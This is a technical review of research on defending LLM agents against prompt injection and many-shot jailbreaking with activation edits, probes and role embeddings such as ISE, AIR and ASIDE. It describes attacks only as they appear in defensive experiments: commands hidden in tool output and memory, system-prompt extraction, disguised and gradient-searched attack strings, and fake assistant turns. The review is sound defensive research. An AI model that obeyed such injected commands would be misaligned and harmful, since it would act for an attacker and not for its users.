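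The experiment in the table can't show that the model picks its tool according to role, because the donor and recipient requests need different tools but are both instructions that the user wants carried out. A coordinate that recorded only whether the text was an instruction or data would have about the same value in both runs, so swapping it wouldn't change the choice of tool. Since the swap nearly always changes the choice, the direction must also separate weather requests from calculator requests.

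This could happen because the direction may encode the model's next task as well as the command's status. If many of the 60 commands behind it are sums, like "Calculate 24 plus 76", it will point partly toward calculating. The printed calculator request is for that same sum. A cleaner test would take the donor state from a prompt to carry out a command and the recipient state from a prompt to summarise the same command, then check whether the model calls the tool.

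The swap passes one check for the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described. In their language-model example, patching one direction had an effect that replacing the whole layer did not. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) therefore compares subspace swaps with whole-state swaps at the same place. In the tool-choice test, swapping the role coordinate never had a larger effect than swapping the whole state, so there is no sign that it activated a pathway that an ordinary state would leave inactive.

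### Early for the command, late for the last token

The late start applies to edits at the last token. Edits to the instruction's own tokens can work much earlier. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (Pola and Balasubramanian, 2025) reports this for three Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. In one task, the prompt lists a fruit and a metal and then asks for one of them. The researchers replaced the model's states at the keyword "fruit" with its states at "metal" from a matching prompt.

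This swap usually changed the answer when made anywhere from the earliest layers up to a certain depth, called the onset, and almost never did after that. In the 8-billion-parameter model, swapping the state at the last token had almost no effect before the onset and some effect after it. By the onset, attention heads have apparently copied the instruction to the end of the prompt, so the answer no longer depends on the keyword.

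This helps explain two results that seem inconsistent. In the July experiment on gpt-oss-20b, editing a hidden command's own tokens at layer 11 had a large effect, whereas Yu and colleagues edited the last token and saw no effect at layers 8 to 16. The experiments used different models and directions, but the choice of tokens alone could explain why only the first found an effect at these layers.

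Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, found the same late pattern at the last token in several other models. In their main model, Qwen3-4B, the system prompt limited the model to customer service for a company, and user messages told it to ignore that limit. When the model obeyed the user, the researchers reran the prompt and replaced its last-token state with the average state from runs in which it had resisted. Up to layer 18 of 36, this rarely changed the outcome. At layer 24, it made the model resist in 92% of cases, although a probe could already detect the user's attempt at layer 1.

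Replacing the whole state at layer 24 reversed about 90% of cases. Replacing only what the layer's attention heads add, or only what its feed-forward part adds, reversed 21% each. Most of the relevant information had therefore arrived from earlier layers, so layer 24 is a convenient place to intercept it but not necessarily where the model makes its decision.

The best layer for editing can come before the best layer for reading. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied directions for emotions in three models that handle text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, their probe read emotions best at layer 27, at the very end of the network. Adding the direction for joy there had no more effect than adding a random one, while adding it at four middle layers had an effect about 26 times as large.

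Part of that ratio comes from editing four layers instead of one. A single edit at layer 18 had about seven times the effect of the edit at layer 27, though even the layer 18 effect was not clearly different from zero. But this order of layers is the reverse of that in the tool-choice test. An edit near the end of a network has few layers left to act through, while later layers can overwrite an edit made at the last token near the start. An experimenter therefore has to choose the layer by testing the edit itself across layers, separately for each kind of token, and not by a probe's accuracy.

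### Where to edit an agent under attack

Yu and colleagues tested which tokens to edit on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks with simulated tools and some tool results contain injected commands. A run counts as *hijacked* if the agent carries out the injected command, and as *resisted* if it ignores the command and finishes the user's task. To get the direction for the edit, they subtracted the average state in resisted runs from the average in hijacked runs. They then applied the same edit at different tokens in 96 runs per model. The table gives the attack success rate.

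| Tokens edited | Qwen-2.5-7B, layer 20 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| Last token before the action | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Injected text | 28.1% | 30.2% |
| Random token in the context | 83.3% | 82.3% |

Editing at the two useful positions cut attack success by 50 to 56 percentage points, while editing at a random token cut it by about one. In Qwen, the edit before the action stopped 51 attacks that had worked without it, and no attack worked only with the edit. The agents still completed about 95% of harmless tasks. In Llama, editing at the last token of the tool output also worked fairly well, lowering attack success to 45%.

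Editing a random token is a fair control for editing the last token before the action, since both edits change a single state. The injected text is usually several tokens long, so a random span of the same length would be a better control for it.

The edit to the injected text works at layer 20, well after the point where Pola and Balasubramanian would expect the instruction's own tokens to stop mattering. Their tasks end with a one-word answer, so the model has to read the keyword only once. But an agent takes several steps with the command still in its context, and can read it again at each step.

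The best position for a probe is also not necessarily the best position for an edit. In Qwen, a probe was more accurate at the last token before the action (0.97 AUROC) than at the injected text (0.84), but the edit worked slightly better at the injected text. The two edits differed by only three runs, so they are best treated as equally good.

Single-token edits have failed in some experiments on agents. Wen and colleagues tested their replacement on AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, InjecAgent, mainly with Mistral-7B. The replacement did no better than a random change of the same size, either at the last token of the prompt or at the token where the agent commits to the attacker's action. In one InjecAgent comparison at layer 16, the replacement reversed 28% of cases and the random change 31%. Wen and colleagues suggest that an agent's decision is spread over the many tokens it generates.

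Wen and colleagues replace the entire state with an average over other tasks, which also discards what the agent was about to do next, while Yu and colleagues change only one coordinate. The replacement also depends heavily on which runs are averaged. For commands hidden in retrieved documents on 300 topics, an average over the resisted runs did no better than a random vector, probably because the differences between topics were much larger than the difference between resisting and complying. With a cleaner average from direct attacks, the replacement worked in 95% of cases on a smaller set.

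Wen and colleagues had only 36 successful attacks on InjecAgent and 10 on AgentDojo, so their test could have missed a moderate effect. They also found that the replacement was much weaker when Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, reversing 21% of cases at the best layer. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only some of its parameters for each token), it reversed 6% at the best layer, against 4% for a random change. Many current agents use this architecture and also reason before answering.

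### The role direction doesn't stop the attacks

The large reductions in the position test came from a direction fitted to attack outcomes. Yu and colleagues compared that kind of direction with their instruction–data direction on a separate set of 240 attacked runs in AgentDojo's Slack environment, where the agent handles workplace messages. Each edit used the conditional subtraction, which changes a state only when it lies above the harmless average.

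| Direction used for the edit | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 32.5% |
| Instruction minus data | 33.8% | 31.6% |
| Random | 34.2% | 32.1% |
| Hijacked minus resisted runs | 21.2% | 19.5% |

In Qwen, these rates correspond to 83 successful attacks without an edit, 81 with the role direction, 82 with a random direction and 51 with the direction from hijacked and resisted runs. The layer can't explain the difference, because all three edits used layer 20. The last direction also worked on families of attacks it wasn't fitted to. When the researchers left out each family in turn and tested on it, attack success in Qwen was still only 24.6%.

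This result matters for any claim that role edits protect a model, because the role direction had done well on every test before it, and any of those tests could reasonably have been taken as evidence of a defence. A probe for the same distinction still worked after the format reversal. Without any refitting, the direction separated hijacked from resisted AgentDojo runs with an AUROC of 0.73 at layer 20 and 0.84 at layer 24. Swapping the coordinate along this direction controlled which tool the model chose. In simple synthetic attacks, editing along it made the model obey much less often, and the same edit reduced the use of injected arguments in tool calls from 88% to 12%.

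In the synthetic result, most of the improvement came from short, blunt commands to output a particular word or number. Commands that depended on an unusual format never worked on the model even without the edit, so the edit couldn't help with them.

The success of the other direction doesn't establish the claim about roles either, because hijacked and resisted runs may differ in much besides role. For example, the direction could represent a plan to send a message, and removing that plan can stop an attack even when the model has identified every sentence's role correctly.

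The null result has limits. If most of the agent's states lie below the harmless average along the role direction, the conditional edit leaves them unchanged, and the test provides little evidence about what a real change of role would do. Counting the states the edit altered would show whether this happened. The direction also comes from the last token of short user messages, where activations may differ considerably from those at the last token of a long agent run. The July experiment got its effect by editing the command's own tokens, with a direction computed at those same tokens. Recomputing the instruction–data direction on tool output and applying it there at several earlier layers might work better.

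### How long a one-token edit lasts

In Qwen, the edit at the last token before the action was less effective at layer 24 than at layer 20. On the 96 runs of the position test, attack success was 31.3% with the edit at layer 20 and 54.2% at layer 24. Yu and colleagues call this increase a rebound, although it is a difference between two sets of runs, not a change over time within one run.

| Length of the run | Runs | Attack success, edit at layer 20 | Attack success, edit at layer 24 |
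|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 40 | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| Two steps | 12 | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| Three steps or more | 44 | 38.6% | 84.1% |

Almost all of the rebound is in the longer runs. With the edit at layer 24, attack success in those runs is about as high as it was for the whole set without any edit. A plausible explanation is that the agent goes back to the tool output, which the edit never touched. Attention to the text that wraps the tool output rises from 0.31 at layer 20 to 0.45 at layer 24, which fits this account but doesn't identify the heads responsible. An edit at layer 24 also leaves only four further layers in which later tokens can pick up the change, compared with eight after an edit at layer 20.

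Wider edits largely fixed the rebound. Editing the whole tool output at layer 24 lowered attack success to 32.3%, and editing at both layers 20 and 22 lowered it to 27.1%. The two-layer edit allowed only four fewer successful attacks than a single edit at layer 20, and its result doesn't show whether repeating the edit would help at layer 24. The researchers tested both fixes on the same 96 runs that had revealed the rebound, so the fixes still need testing on new runs.

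Editing several layers also helped in an experiment on an unrelated concept. *Stories in Space* (2026) steers a model's representation of happiness and measures it with probes at later layers. The effect of editing one layer disappeared within a few layers and the model's behaviour stayed the same, but the effect of editing a range of layers persisted to the output.

*VERS* (2026) directly measured how much an edited state influences later tokens through the key–value cache. The method reduces expressions of doubt in a reasoning model by editing its state at each paragraph break, about 36 times per answer. To isolate the cache's effect, the experiment ran 789 finished answers through the model again, once with the edits and once without, keeping every word the same. The edited states had very little effect on later tokens. Steering still removed at least 99% of detected doubt even at the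 50th paragraph, evidently because the method repeated the edit at every break.

But there is good evidence that a brief edit can be enough. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered four models on five tasks for only a short stretch of tokens, starting at the last token of the prompt. Editing even a single token often achieved much of the effect of steering the whole answer, with less damage to the model's general abilities. It could also control the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning.

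The difference may depend on whether the generated text prolongs the edit's effect. If an edit makes a model begin its answer in a certain format, those first words make the model more likely to continue in that format. *VERS* kept the words fixed, which removes this effect, one of the main ways an early edit can last. An injected command works against the edit because the agent reads the command again at every step. A short edit might therefore be enough to make a model write like a user, but not to stop it from misreading a web page throughout a task.

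### What later tokens read from the rest of the prompt

Instructions to adopt a persona, though different from chat roles, show clearly why an edit at one position can fail. *As X, Do Y* (Xu, 2026) studied prompts that combine a persona with a task, such as an experienced doctor reviewing a business plan. To find the persona's contribution to the state at the last prompt token, Xu subtracted the state for a neutral persona from the state for the doctor, using a neutral task in both. Xu then removed this component at layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B and checked whether the answer contained words typical of the persona, such as "symptoms" or "diagnosis".

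| Condition | Answers with words typical of the persona |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, no edit | 16 of 24 |
| Full prompt, persona component removed at the last token | 15 of 24 |
| Persona left out of the prompt | 1 of 24 |

The removal made almost no difference, but deleting the persona from the text made a very large difference. As the model writes, each new token can attend directly to the description of the doctor in the prompt, and the edit doesn't reach those tokens.

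Adding the component did not reproduce the effect of the text either. Xu gave the model a prompt about "a thoughtful person" and inserted the predicted state for the full persona at the last token. Xu then measured the KL divergence between the model's next-word probabilities and those under the real persona prompt, which is zero when the two match. It fell only from 3.05 to 2.84. Inserting the state from the real persona prompt lowered it to 2.64, so even a perfect copy of that state removed only about 13% of the divergence. Inserting predicted states at three or five layers gave about 2.8, and at seven or nine layers about 3.0, hardly better than no edit.

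Yu and colleagues improved their results by editing two layers, but editing more layers at one token cannot supply information that the model reads from other tokens. Xu replaced the true state at the last token with the sum of a separate persona effect and task effect, and at layer 6 the output barely changed. This result seems more encouraging for one-token edits, but the replacement would also be harmless if the state at that token and layer hardly mattered, as in the early layers of the tool-choice test.

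The cached-value edits by Zeng and colleagues avoid this limitation because they cover all of the system's and user's instructions, and every later token attends to the edited version. In one set of conflicts between these instructions, the edits raised Llama-3.1-70B's compliance with the system's instructions from 5% to 92%.

For a user–assistant edit, this suggests starting at the tokens of the words that the model attributes to the wrong speaker. If an agent treats its own earlier "Yes, go ahead" as the user's permission to delete a file, an edit at the last token before the deletion might prevent it. But the words would remain in the context with the wrong role, and the agent could treat them as permission again before the next deletion.

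### Readable across sources, effective in only one

Yu and colleagues removed the directions that distinguish three channels, or kinds of source, and a probe could still detect the role. The result was similar with two other prompt formats, and in the base version of Qwen the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.912 to 0.887. The behavioural edit kept 96% of its effect on attack success after the same directions were removed.

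An edit fitted to one channel does not reliably work in others. A direction fitted to synthetic tool output cut attack success there from 85% to 15%, but had almost no effect on AgentDojo's Slack tasks or on commands planted in an agent's stored memory. A direction fitted to memory cut attacks through memory from 62% to 19%, but had little effect elsewhere. Directions also failed to transfer between two parts of AgentDojo. With a direction fitted to the Slack tasks, attack success on office-workspace tasks was 30.5%, compared with 31.2% without an edit.

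Removing the channel directions changed so little that a source label in the edit direction can't by itself explain the poor transfer. The useful part of each direction may instead represent something about the particular actions the attacks are meant to trigger, such as sending a message in one setting and editing a calendar in another. Fitting a new direction for each setting at least requires few training runs. In the Slack environment, 32 runs gave about three-quarters of the effect of 240.

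Attackers can also change the wording. In Qwen, the direction for synthetic tool output lowered the success rate of plain commands from 85% to 9%, but that of commands with digits in place of some letters only from 62% to 49%. A direction fitted to disguised commands lowered the success rate of the disguised commands to 22%. When attackers adapted to the defence, a fixed direction in Llama did not help, with attack success at 26.3% before the edit and 27.4% after it.

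When this happens, the model may still contain the information an edit would need. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether an agent's latest tool result contained an injected command. The probes worked in eight models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters. The best layer ranged from the second of 32 in one model to the later layers in others. In Qwen3-8B, a probe still had an AUROC of 0.999 on attacks that another model had rewritten until they succeeded.

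Dong and colleagues use the probe only for detection and don't edit the activations. When the probe's reading is high, the software starts the model's reasoning with a short warning about injected instructions. On difficult AgentDojo tasks, this cut attack success from 47.2% to 2.9% in Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero in Qwen3.5-27B. The warning stays in the context, where every later token can attend to it, and using it doesn't require finding the layer and direction at which an edit would work.

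## Can a role signal added at every token keep the roles apart?

A warning or a role tag occupies one place in the text, and later tokens have to draw on it from there. The software around a chat model already knows the role of every token, so it could mark each token directly. If r(t) is the role of token t, the software adds that role's fixed vector s to the token's state h:

$$h_t' = h_t + s_{r(t)}$$

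Users can't forge this mark or real role tags, so any advantage of the mark has to come from adding it to every token. In *Instructional Segment Embedding*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that tags put the role information in only a few tokens, and that this signal probably fades over a long text such as a novel. A vector added at every token stays equally strong throughout the text.

Most researchers who have added a role signal at every token also fine-tune the model, so the vectors don't have to match any role direction the model already has. Fine-tuned models with such a signal have been harder to hijack, in some tests much harder. But nearly all of the evidence is about separating instructions from data, and only one small study deals directly with user and assistant text.

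### User and assistant vectors in Llama 3

That study used many-shot jailbreaking on Llama 3. This attack fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant repeatedly misbehaves. The model tends to continue the pattern as if it had written the assistant's lines, even though all the text is inside real user tags. Adding a user vector to every token of the invented dialogue might help the model distinguish those lines from its own.

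The researchers measured the loss on a final reply that continues the misbehaviour, after different numbers of invented exchanges. A higher loss means that the model is less likely to write the reply. With n exchanges, the loss roughly follows a power law:

$$L(n) = C\,n^{-\alpha}$$

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope −α. Earlier work had found that ordinary fine-tuning against the attack raises C but leaves α unchanged. If C is 8 and α is 0.5, the loss falls to 1 after 64 exchanges. Doubling C raises that number to 256, while halving α raises it to 4,096, so the researchers mainly hoped for a flatter slope.

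They first tried the vectors without any training. The user vector was the model's starting vector, or *embedding*, for the word "user", and the assistant vector was its embedding for "assistant". They added the matching vector to the embedding of every user and assistant token, scaled to that embedding's length. The slope became flatter, and the loss on ordinary conversations changed little. But the loss rose on good replies, in which the assistant breaks the pattern and refuses or answers politely, so the model became less likely to recover from the attack. This version added vectors but did not remove the other role's component.

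Next, they fine-tuned the model with the vectors in place on about 2,000 examples, which included ordinary conversations and attacks that end in a good reply. A control model had the same training without the vectors. One version added the vectors only to the embeddings, at 0.8 times their length. The other edited the residual stream at every layer except the last:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\,r + \gamma \lVert h \rVert\, r - (h \cdot p)\,p$$

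Here r is the vector for the token's own role, p is the vector for the other role, both have length one, and γ is 0.5. The edit replaces the state's component along r with one of a fixed relative size and removes its component along p. (If r and p overlap, neither step is exact.)

Both versions flattened the slope more than the control training did, and editing every layer worked better than editing the embeddings. The loss on good replies now fell. In attacks where the invented assistant insults the user, the control training made the model more likely to join in. The researchers suspect this happened because Claude wrote both the insults and much of the training data.

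The model still handled ordinary conversation well, and the researchers saw no drop in quality in sample replies. However, the version that edited every layer did worse than the control at predicting number sequences, and its slope on that task was also flatter. Like the attack, this harmless task requires picking up a pattern from the prompt. Some of the protection may therefore come from the model learning less from its context, whoever wrote the text. The researchers suggest that they added the vectors too late, after nearly all of the model's chat training, and that adding them from the start of that training might avoid the side effect.

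Swapping the vectors while keeping the words the same would help distinguish these explanations. If the fine-tuned model continued the misbehaviour more often when the invented assistant's lines carried the assistant vector, it would have to be using the vector to identify the speaker.

### Three designs that train a signal into the model

Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE) adds a vector to each token's embedding to mark the token as system text, user text, outside data or the model's output. Fine-tuning trains these four vectors along with the rest of the model.

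Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, suspected that a signal added only at the embedding loses its effect in later layers. Their design, AIR, learns a separate set of vectors for every layer and one more set for after the last layer. A model with 32 layers, three roles and states of 4,096 entries needs only about 400,000 extra parameters, or 0.005% of its size.

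*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees and leaves those of instruction tokens unchanged. The rotation takes the entries in pairs and turns each (x₁, x₂) into (−x₂, x₁), so (2, 1) becomes (−1, 2), which has the same length and is at right angles to the original. The direction of the change depends on the token, whereas an added vector shifts every token in the same direction. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to read the rotated embeddings. In Qwen3-8B, 90 degrees separated instructions from data better than any other angle tested. A 180-degree rotation moves each embedding further but leaves it on the same line through the origin.

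The designs differ in which roles they separate:

| Design | Where the signal enters | Groups with different signals | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors in Llama 3 | Embeddings, or nearly every layer | User; assistant | Invented assistant lines in user text |
| ISE | Embeddings | System; user; data; output | Commands in data or user text, and attempts to extract the system prompt |
| AIR | Every layer | System and user instructions together; data; output | Commands in data |
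| ASIDE | Embeddings | Instructions; data | Commands in data, and attacks on a system prompt by user text marked as data |

AIR cannot separate a system prompt from a user's request, and ASIDE has no separate signal for the assistant. ISE and AIR mark the model's output, but the experiments use single-turn conversations, so the model never has to distinguish its own earlier messages from the user's.

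One of the attacks on ISE comes close to testing this. It puts a fake finished answer into the data, followed by a new command, so it works best if the model mistakes the fake answer for its own. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B without any attack examples. The model resisted this attack 7% of the time with special tokens marking the boundaries, and 40% of the time when ISE was added. This was the largest improvement for any attack in that set.

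### How much protection the signals give

In the same test, ISE lowered the average success rate of four simple attacks from 49% to 34%. When the training data included attacks, special tokens alone stopped nearly all attacks of the same kind. ISE still lowered the success rate from 17% to 10% when the attacker put commands at both the beginning and the end of the data. The model's general ability hardly changed.

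Wu and colleagues also found that ISE made models reveal their system prompts less often. But the most resistant model was one of the weakest at following instructions. Attacks sometimes got it to repeat only part of the prompt, which counted as a successful defence.

Zverev and colleagues tested ISE on the same base model, with a similar training set and the same four kinds of attack, and found almost no benefit. The attacks succeeded 45.3% of the time without ISE and 44.2% with it. Across their six models, ISE also did not consistently improve the separation of instructions from data. A stronger baseline is unlikely to fully explain the difference from Wu and colleagues' result, because both baselines had special tokens, although Zverev and colleagues' baseline also had a prompt explaining which part was data.

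A learned vector can also start out too small to have much effect. Kariyappa and Suh found that their usual starting vectors worked for Llama but gave weak protection in Qwen, whose internal states are much larger. Starting with vectors five times as large improved the protection. They also used the larger size for ISE in Qwen.

Simple attacks almost never worked against any of the models that Kariyappa and Suh trained to resist them. They therefore used a gradient-based search to find tokens that make the model print one fixed word. The table shows how often the search succeeded. Supervised training teaches the model to produce good replies, and preference training teaches it to prefer good replies to bad ones.

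| Model and training | Special tokens | ISE | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, supervised | 38% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, preference | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, supervised | 88% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, preference | 32% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 77% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, preference | 13% | 4% | 2.8% |

AIR has the lowest rate in every row, and the result is strongest in the smallest model. Kariyappa and Suh report that it cuts the success rate by a factor of 1.6 to 9.2 compared with the next best design, although the factor in the last row is only about 1.4. The supervised and preference rows aren't comparable with each other, because the search ran for 50 steps in the supervised rows and 200 in the preference rows. All the attacks also have the same target word, so the table provides little evidence about how well an agent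 would resist many different commands over a long task.

ASIDE's training data contains no attacks, so its results are easier to attribute to the signal. Zverev and colleagues placed an extra command in either the instructions or the data. They took the commands that the model followed in the instructions and scored separation as the share of these that it ignored in the data. ASIDE raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over a standard model.

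Mistral 7B had the largest gain, but the share of extra commands in the instructions that it followed also fell from 45% to 25%, so some of the gain could reflect a general drop in following extra commands. Qwen3-8B gives better evidence because its separation score rose from 45% to 71% while the share of commands in the instructions that it followed rose from 59% to 66%.

ASIDE also lowered the average success rate of commands hidden in ordinary text from 14.7% to 4.9%, and of commands hidden in code from 15.3% to 8.8%. For attacks on a system prompt in user text, the success rate fell by about 9 percentage points on two benchmarks, by less than 3 on a third, and not at all on a fourth.

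In the most informative experiment, Zverev and colleagues took a trained ASIDE model and gave the tokens of a hidden command ordinary instruction embeddings, while the data around it kept its rotated embeddings. The model followed the command almost twice as often as when the same words had rotated embeddings. The rotation therefore affects whether the model follows a command, which a probe could not establish.

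Probes help explain why ISE performed poorly in these tests. In both the ISE and ASIDE models, a linear classifier could separate instructions from data perfectly at the embeddings. In later layers, the classifier's accuracy fell to about the standard model's level in the ISE model but stayed higher in the ASIDE model. This fits Kariyappa and Suh's suspicion that a vector added at the input loses its effect in later layers.

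To check whether the model had learned to reverse the rotation, Zverev and colleagues also compared the last token's state in the ASIDE and standard models. The average cosine similarity started near 0, rose to 0.8 by layer 8 and ended at about 0.7, whereas the ISE model's states reached a similarity above 0.9. The early layers apparently undo much of the rotation, but not all of it. Two separately trained models would differ somewhat even without the rotation, so the swap is stronger evidence that the signal persists.

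### Training can teach a shortcut instead of a role

A model can become more resistant to attacks without learning to distinguish roles. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, point out that researchers usually put attacks only in user text, in both training and testing. A model that had learned only what attacks look like would do just as well on these tests as one that had learned who was speaking.

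They checked this for system and user text in GPT-3.5, using system prompts that tell the model to refuse certain requests. They inserted a sentence cancelling these limits into either the user's message or the system prompt. The original model refused 100% of the time when the sentence came from the user and 74% when it came from the system. After fine-tuning on attacks, it refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time, so the training had made the model *less* sensitive to the role. (A system prompt that cancels its own rules is an odd instruction, and refusing may be reasonable, but the difference between the roles had still almost disappeared.)

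For a cleaner test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples. In each one, the system prompt gave a task, such as classifying a question, and the user's text could be read either as material for that task or as a separate request. They trained the model to treat the text as material, then tested it on real attacks, which it had not seen in training.

On one set of attempts to extract the system prompt, resistance rose from 4% to 33%. In one of the remaining failures, the user asked for a grammar check, which resembled the tasks in the training set's system prompts, and the model obeyed. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's answers stayed largely the same. It had learned to follow certain kinds of task wherever they appeared. Adding swapped examples to the training set raised resistance to 96%.

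The improved model still relied on position. In a simplified version of the test, it resisted every attack when the key instruction opened the system prompt, but fewer than half when a few general sentences came first, such as a statement that the model is an AI assistant. Meaningless filler also weakened its resistance, as did changing only the tokens' position numbers. The model had learned to prioritize whatever came earliest, which fits the finding that Systemness falls with distance from the start.

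Wang and colleagues suspect that models take shortcuts like these because the role tags are a weak signal. They also mark every token, but they do it through the position numbers, leaving a gap of 256 or 512 between the last system token and the first user token, and then fine-tune. With the original training set, this raised resistance to the extraction attempts from 33% to 62% in Llama and from 70% to 92% in Gemma. Training the embeddings of the tag tokens instead gave only 35% and 75%. Performance on ordinary inputs stayed about the same, though on one set of attacks Llama's resistance fell from 90% to 85%.

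Llama models encode how far apart two tokens are, so a gap in the position numbers makes the user's text look distant from the system prompt but doesn't label it as the user's. A long document could create a similar distance within one message. A conversation with many turns would also need a rule for numbering each change of speaker, which these tests didn't require because they used a single system prompt and user message.

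### Why a model may ignore the new signal

A role vector doesn't automatically stop a model from relying on style to tell the roles apart. In ordinary chats, style and vector nearly always indicate the same role, so the model can learn to use either one. It also starts learning style much earlier, because it sees dialogue and other recognisable kinds of writing throughout its early training, before any role vectors exist.

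In a simplified calculation, one misleading training passage can influence a classifier as much as 99 ordinary ones combined. Suppose a logistic classifier identifies the speaker from style alone. Style indicates the correct role in 99 of 100 passages, and the classifier always assigns a probability of 99% to the role that style indicates. Each passage contributes to the update of the classifier's weights in proportion to the probability the classifier assigned to the wrong role. The 99 ordinary passages contribute 0.01 each, or 0.99 in total, and the single misleading passage also contributes 0.99.

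These two pushes cancel for the weight on style but add up to 1.98 for the weight on the new signal, which is right every time. Without the misleading passage, both weights would get the same push of 0.99, which would shrink as the classifier became more confident. Training would then not favor the new signal over style. A few passages whose style conflicts with their role can therefore have a large effect on what the classifier learns.

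In 2026, a participant in the online discussion of the role-confusion essay argued for both remedies, introducing the role signal during early training and later adding examples in which style and signal conflict. If all the conflicting examples are attacks, however, the model can again learn to recognise attacks. The conflicts should also occur in harmless text, and in both directions, as with the exchanged system and user messages. Training also has to reward the right behaviour, because a model could identify the speaker correctly and still obey the wrong one.

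ASIDE worked without examples designed to create such conflicts, so such examples aren't strictly necessary. Perhaps a rotation is harder for a model to cancel than an added vector, since the model has to adapt to the rotation just to read the data. A model can cancel an added vector by subtracting it. The researchers who worked on Llama 3 worried that theirs would learn to do this, because the added vectors disturb the model at first and the quickest way to lower the loss may be to undo the disturbance. They considered changing how training treats the edit to make this slightly harder.

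Another participant in the discussion had recently tried several such designs and found only small gains over the baselines in some pilot experiments.

### A proposal to correct the roles without training

A third participant in the discussion of the essay by Ye and colleagues proposed skipping the training and using the role directions that the model already has. At every token, the software would suppress the directions for the wrong roles and add the one for the right role. The model wouldn't have to learn to follow a new signal, because the edit would set its existing role representation directly. The per-token procedure described earlier is similar, and gives the arithmetic for doing both at once.

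No one appears to have tested the full proposal. The untrained condition in Llama 3 comes close. It marked every user and assistant token with the right role, which made good replies less likely. But it used the embeddings of two words instead of directions found in the model's role representations, and it did not remove the wrong role's component.

The July 2026 experiment in *steering role confusion* used a role direction, but edited only the hidden command's tokens. Russinovich edited all tool output, but mostly along a direction fitted to attack outcomes. Neither experiment corrected both user and assistant text in the same conversation.

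A good control for the full proposal would apply the same vectors at the same strengths but shuffle the role labels among the passages. If shuffled labels protected the model as well as correct ones, the protection would come from disturbing the model and not from correcting its roles.

The simplest problem with the proposal is that role directions overlap, so correcting one role component without disturbing another can take a large edit. In some models, reasoning also isn't linearly separable from the other roles, so the software might not have a reliable direction for it.

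Quoted text is harder to handle because a role label records which channel text came through, not who wrote it. If an agent reads a web page with a hidden command and quotes the command in its summary, the quotation becomes assistant text. The edit would remove the quotation's tool component and add an assistant component, which could make a stranger's command look more like the agent's own plan. The trained designs have the same problem if they mark all of the model's output the same way.

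The edit could also stop an agent from doing what its user asked. For example, a user may ask the agent to follow the installation steps in a file, which arrive as tool output, and the edit could push those steps toward "material to use but never obey". Another participant in the discussion noted that tool output also varies in how much trust it deserves. The result of a short program may be more reliable than the user's own guess, while a web page may be malicious, but a single tool direction shifts both the same way.

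The edit could also make style harder for the model to detect, because style and role tags share some directions. A trained signal could avoid this, because training can teach the model to read the role from a new vector or rotation without changing its existing representation of style.
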